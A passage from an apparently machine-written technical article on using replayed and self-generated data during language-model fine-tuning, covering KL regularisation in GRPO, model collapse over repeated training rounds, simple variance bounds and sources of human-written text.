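The stored answers prevented most of Llama's loss and added to Qwen's gain. The set of stored answers can also be small. In another SQL run, the model rehearsed only the 692 of 8,958 questions that it had answered correctly in all eight attempts. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, it reached 73.5% accuracy with 16 attempts, compared with 67.7% for GRPO, and its single-attempt accuracy was also higher.

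Answers sampled once and stored worked for Li, Zhou and colleagues but failed in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because the two groups used them for different purposes. Chen and colleagues relied on them to teach the new task. Li, Zhou and colleagues taught the difficult questions through reward training on fresh answers and used the stored ones only for questions the model had already mastered.

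The result from *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* mentioned earlier, which favoured reverse KL for mathematics, seems to support the opposite conclusion. With the usual GRPO estimate of KL, reverse KL scored higher on five of six benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on one set of 500 problems. It scored lower on the sixth, the 2025 edition of a competition exam, with 11.8% against 18.9%.

But that experiment measured both forward and reverse KL on the policy's current answers. Its forward KL penalty used no stored examples of methods the policy had stopped using, so the experiment did not test rehearsal. It is better evidence about how to penalise new answers during mathematics training than about whether to replay old ones.

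### What self-generated text leaves out

Self-generated text has the same gaps on rare subjects as the model. Suppose one document in 100,000 in the original data describes a certain disease. A random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 10% chance of including one. If the model writes about the disease a tenth as often as people did, an equally large sample of its text has about a 1% chance. A developer with the original data can search for documents on the disease and add them. Prompting the model for more text on the disease makes the subject more common in the replay data but can't supply facts the model never learned.

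The model's errors also carry over into its replay data. Li, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by storing only correct answers, but checking answers about history or medicine is much harder than checking SQL. Checking also can't help with questions the model never answers correctly, because there is no correct answer to store.

### Errors over many rounds

Model collapse is the progressive decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, and a late stage, in which outputs become narrow and lose the structure of the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that repeated fine-tuning on generated data can cause collapse even when the first model learned from real data.

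A simple case shows why keeping the original data helps. Suppose each model learns one number, the average of n examples, and then writes n examples for the next model. Let σ² be the variance of individual examples. The first model's estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If every later model trains only on the latest batch, each round adds the same amount again, and after T rounds the variance is

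T · σ²/n.

If the developer instead adds each batch to a pool that includes the original examples, the batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the pool. It shifts the average by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much variance. The total is

(σ²/n) · ( 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T² ),

which never exceeds 1.65 · σ²/n. The error stays bounded although the original examples make up a shrinking share of the pool. But it also never falls below the first model's error. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that accumulating data can prevent collapse but cannot make the models better from round to round.

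*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows how damage grows when generated data replace the original. For models that fit bell curves, it proves that the expected distance from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − exp( −T² · d / (128π · n) ),

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. With 100 samples per dimension, this minimum is only 0.0025 after 10 rounds but 0.63 after 200. The actual damage may be larger. The same work finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the qualitative picture.

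A little real data can prevent errors from growing without limit, but it may not keep the model improving. In a proof cited in *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from bringing further gains. The two results are compatible because they concern different harms. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that definitions of collapse vary.

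Nobody yet knows exactly how much human data a real language model needs. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) show that an earlier minimum for human data can become meaningless when there are very many possible outputs, because it relied on straight-line distance. They derive new guarantees from a geometry suited to probabilities and conclude that the required share of human data differs from earlier estimates.

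Selecting the best outputs is another remedy. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes work in which retraining on outputs chosen by people or a reward model can prevent collapse but also moves the model toward the selectors' preferences. This shift is a drawback for an anchor. If the reward model used in training also selects the replay data, its errors will enter the data meant to guard against them.

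Developers can avoid compounding errors by sampling text once from the first model and reusing it in every later round. That text doesn't cover abilities the model gains later, so each round also needs some new examples. Marek and colleagues' small arithmetic model succeeded when it generated fresh replay data before each of three new tasks, but this is weak evidence about a product that developers retrain for years.

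### Finding text that people wrote

Web text is becoming a less dependable source of human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes an internet increasingly full of generated content that readers can't distinguish from human-made content. A data term computed on a recent web crawl may therefore pull a policy partly toward imitating other models.

*SynthSentry* (2026) observes that most remedies for collapse assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has labels. Someone who downloads an unlabelled collection of web pages may meet none of these conditions. *SynthSentry* therefore tries to detect whether a collection is contaminated.

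Contamination should do less harm when a developer uses the text only to compare the policy's predictions with the old model's, as Marek and colleagues did with the borrowed text in the Verilog experiment. This comparison preserves what the old model learned but doesn't add human knowledge.

Text from before chatbots became common is safer, though it lacks later facts and language. Another option is to use records whose authors are known. For the Welsh examples in Jupiter-N, Drayson used parliamentary proceedings and legislation translated by professionals. This text has fewer errors than web text, but it is all formal, and Drayson warns that the model may do worse in everyday Welsh.
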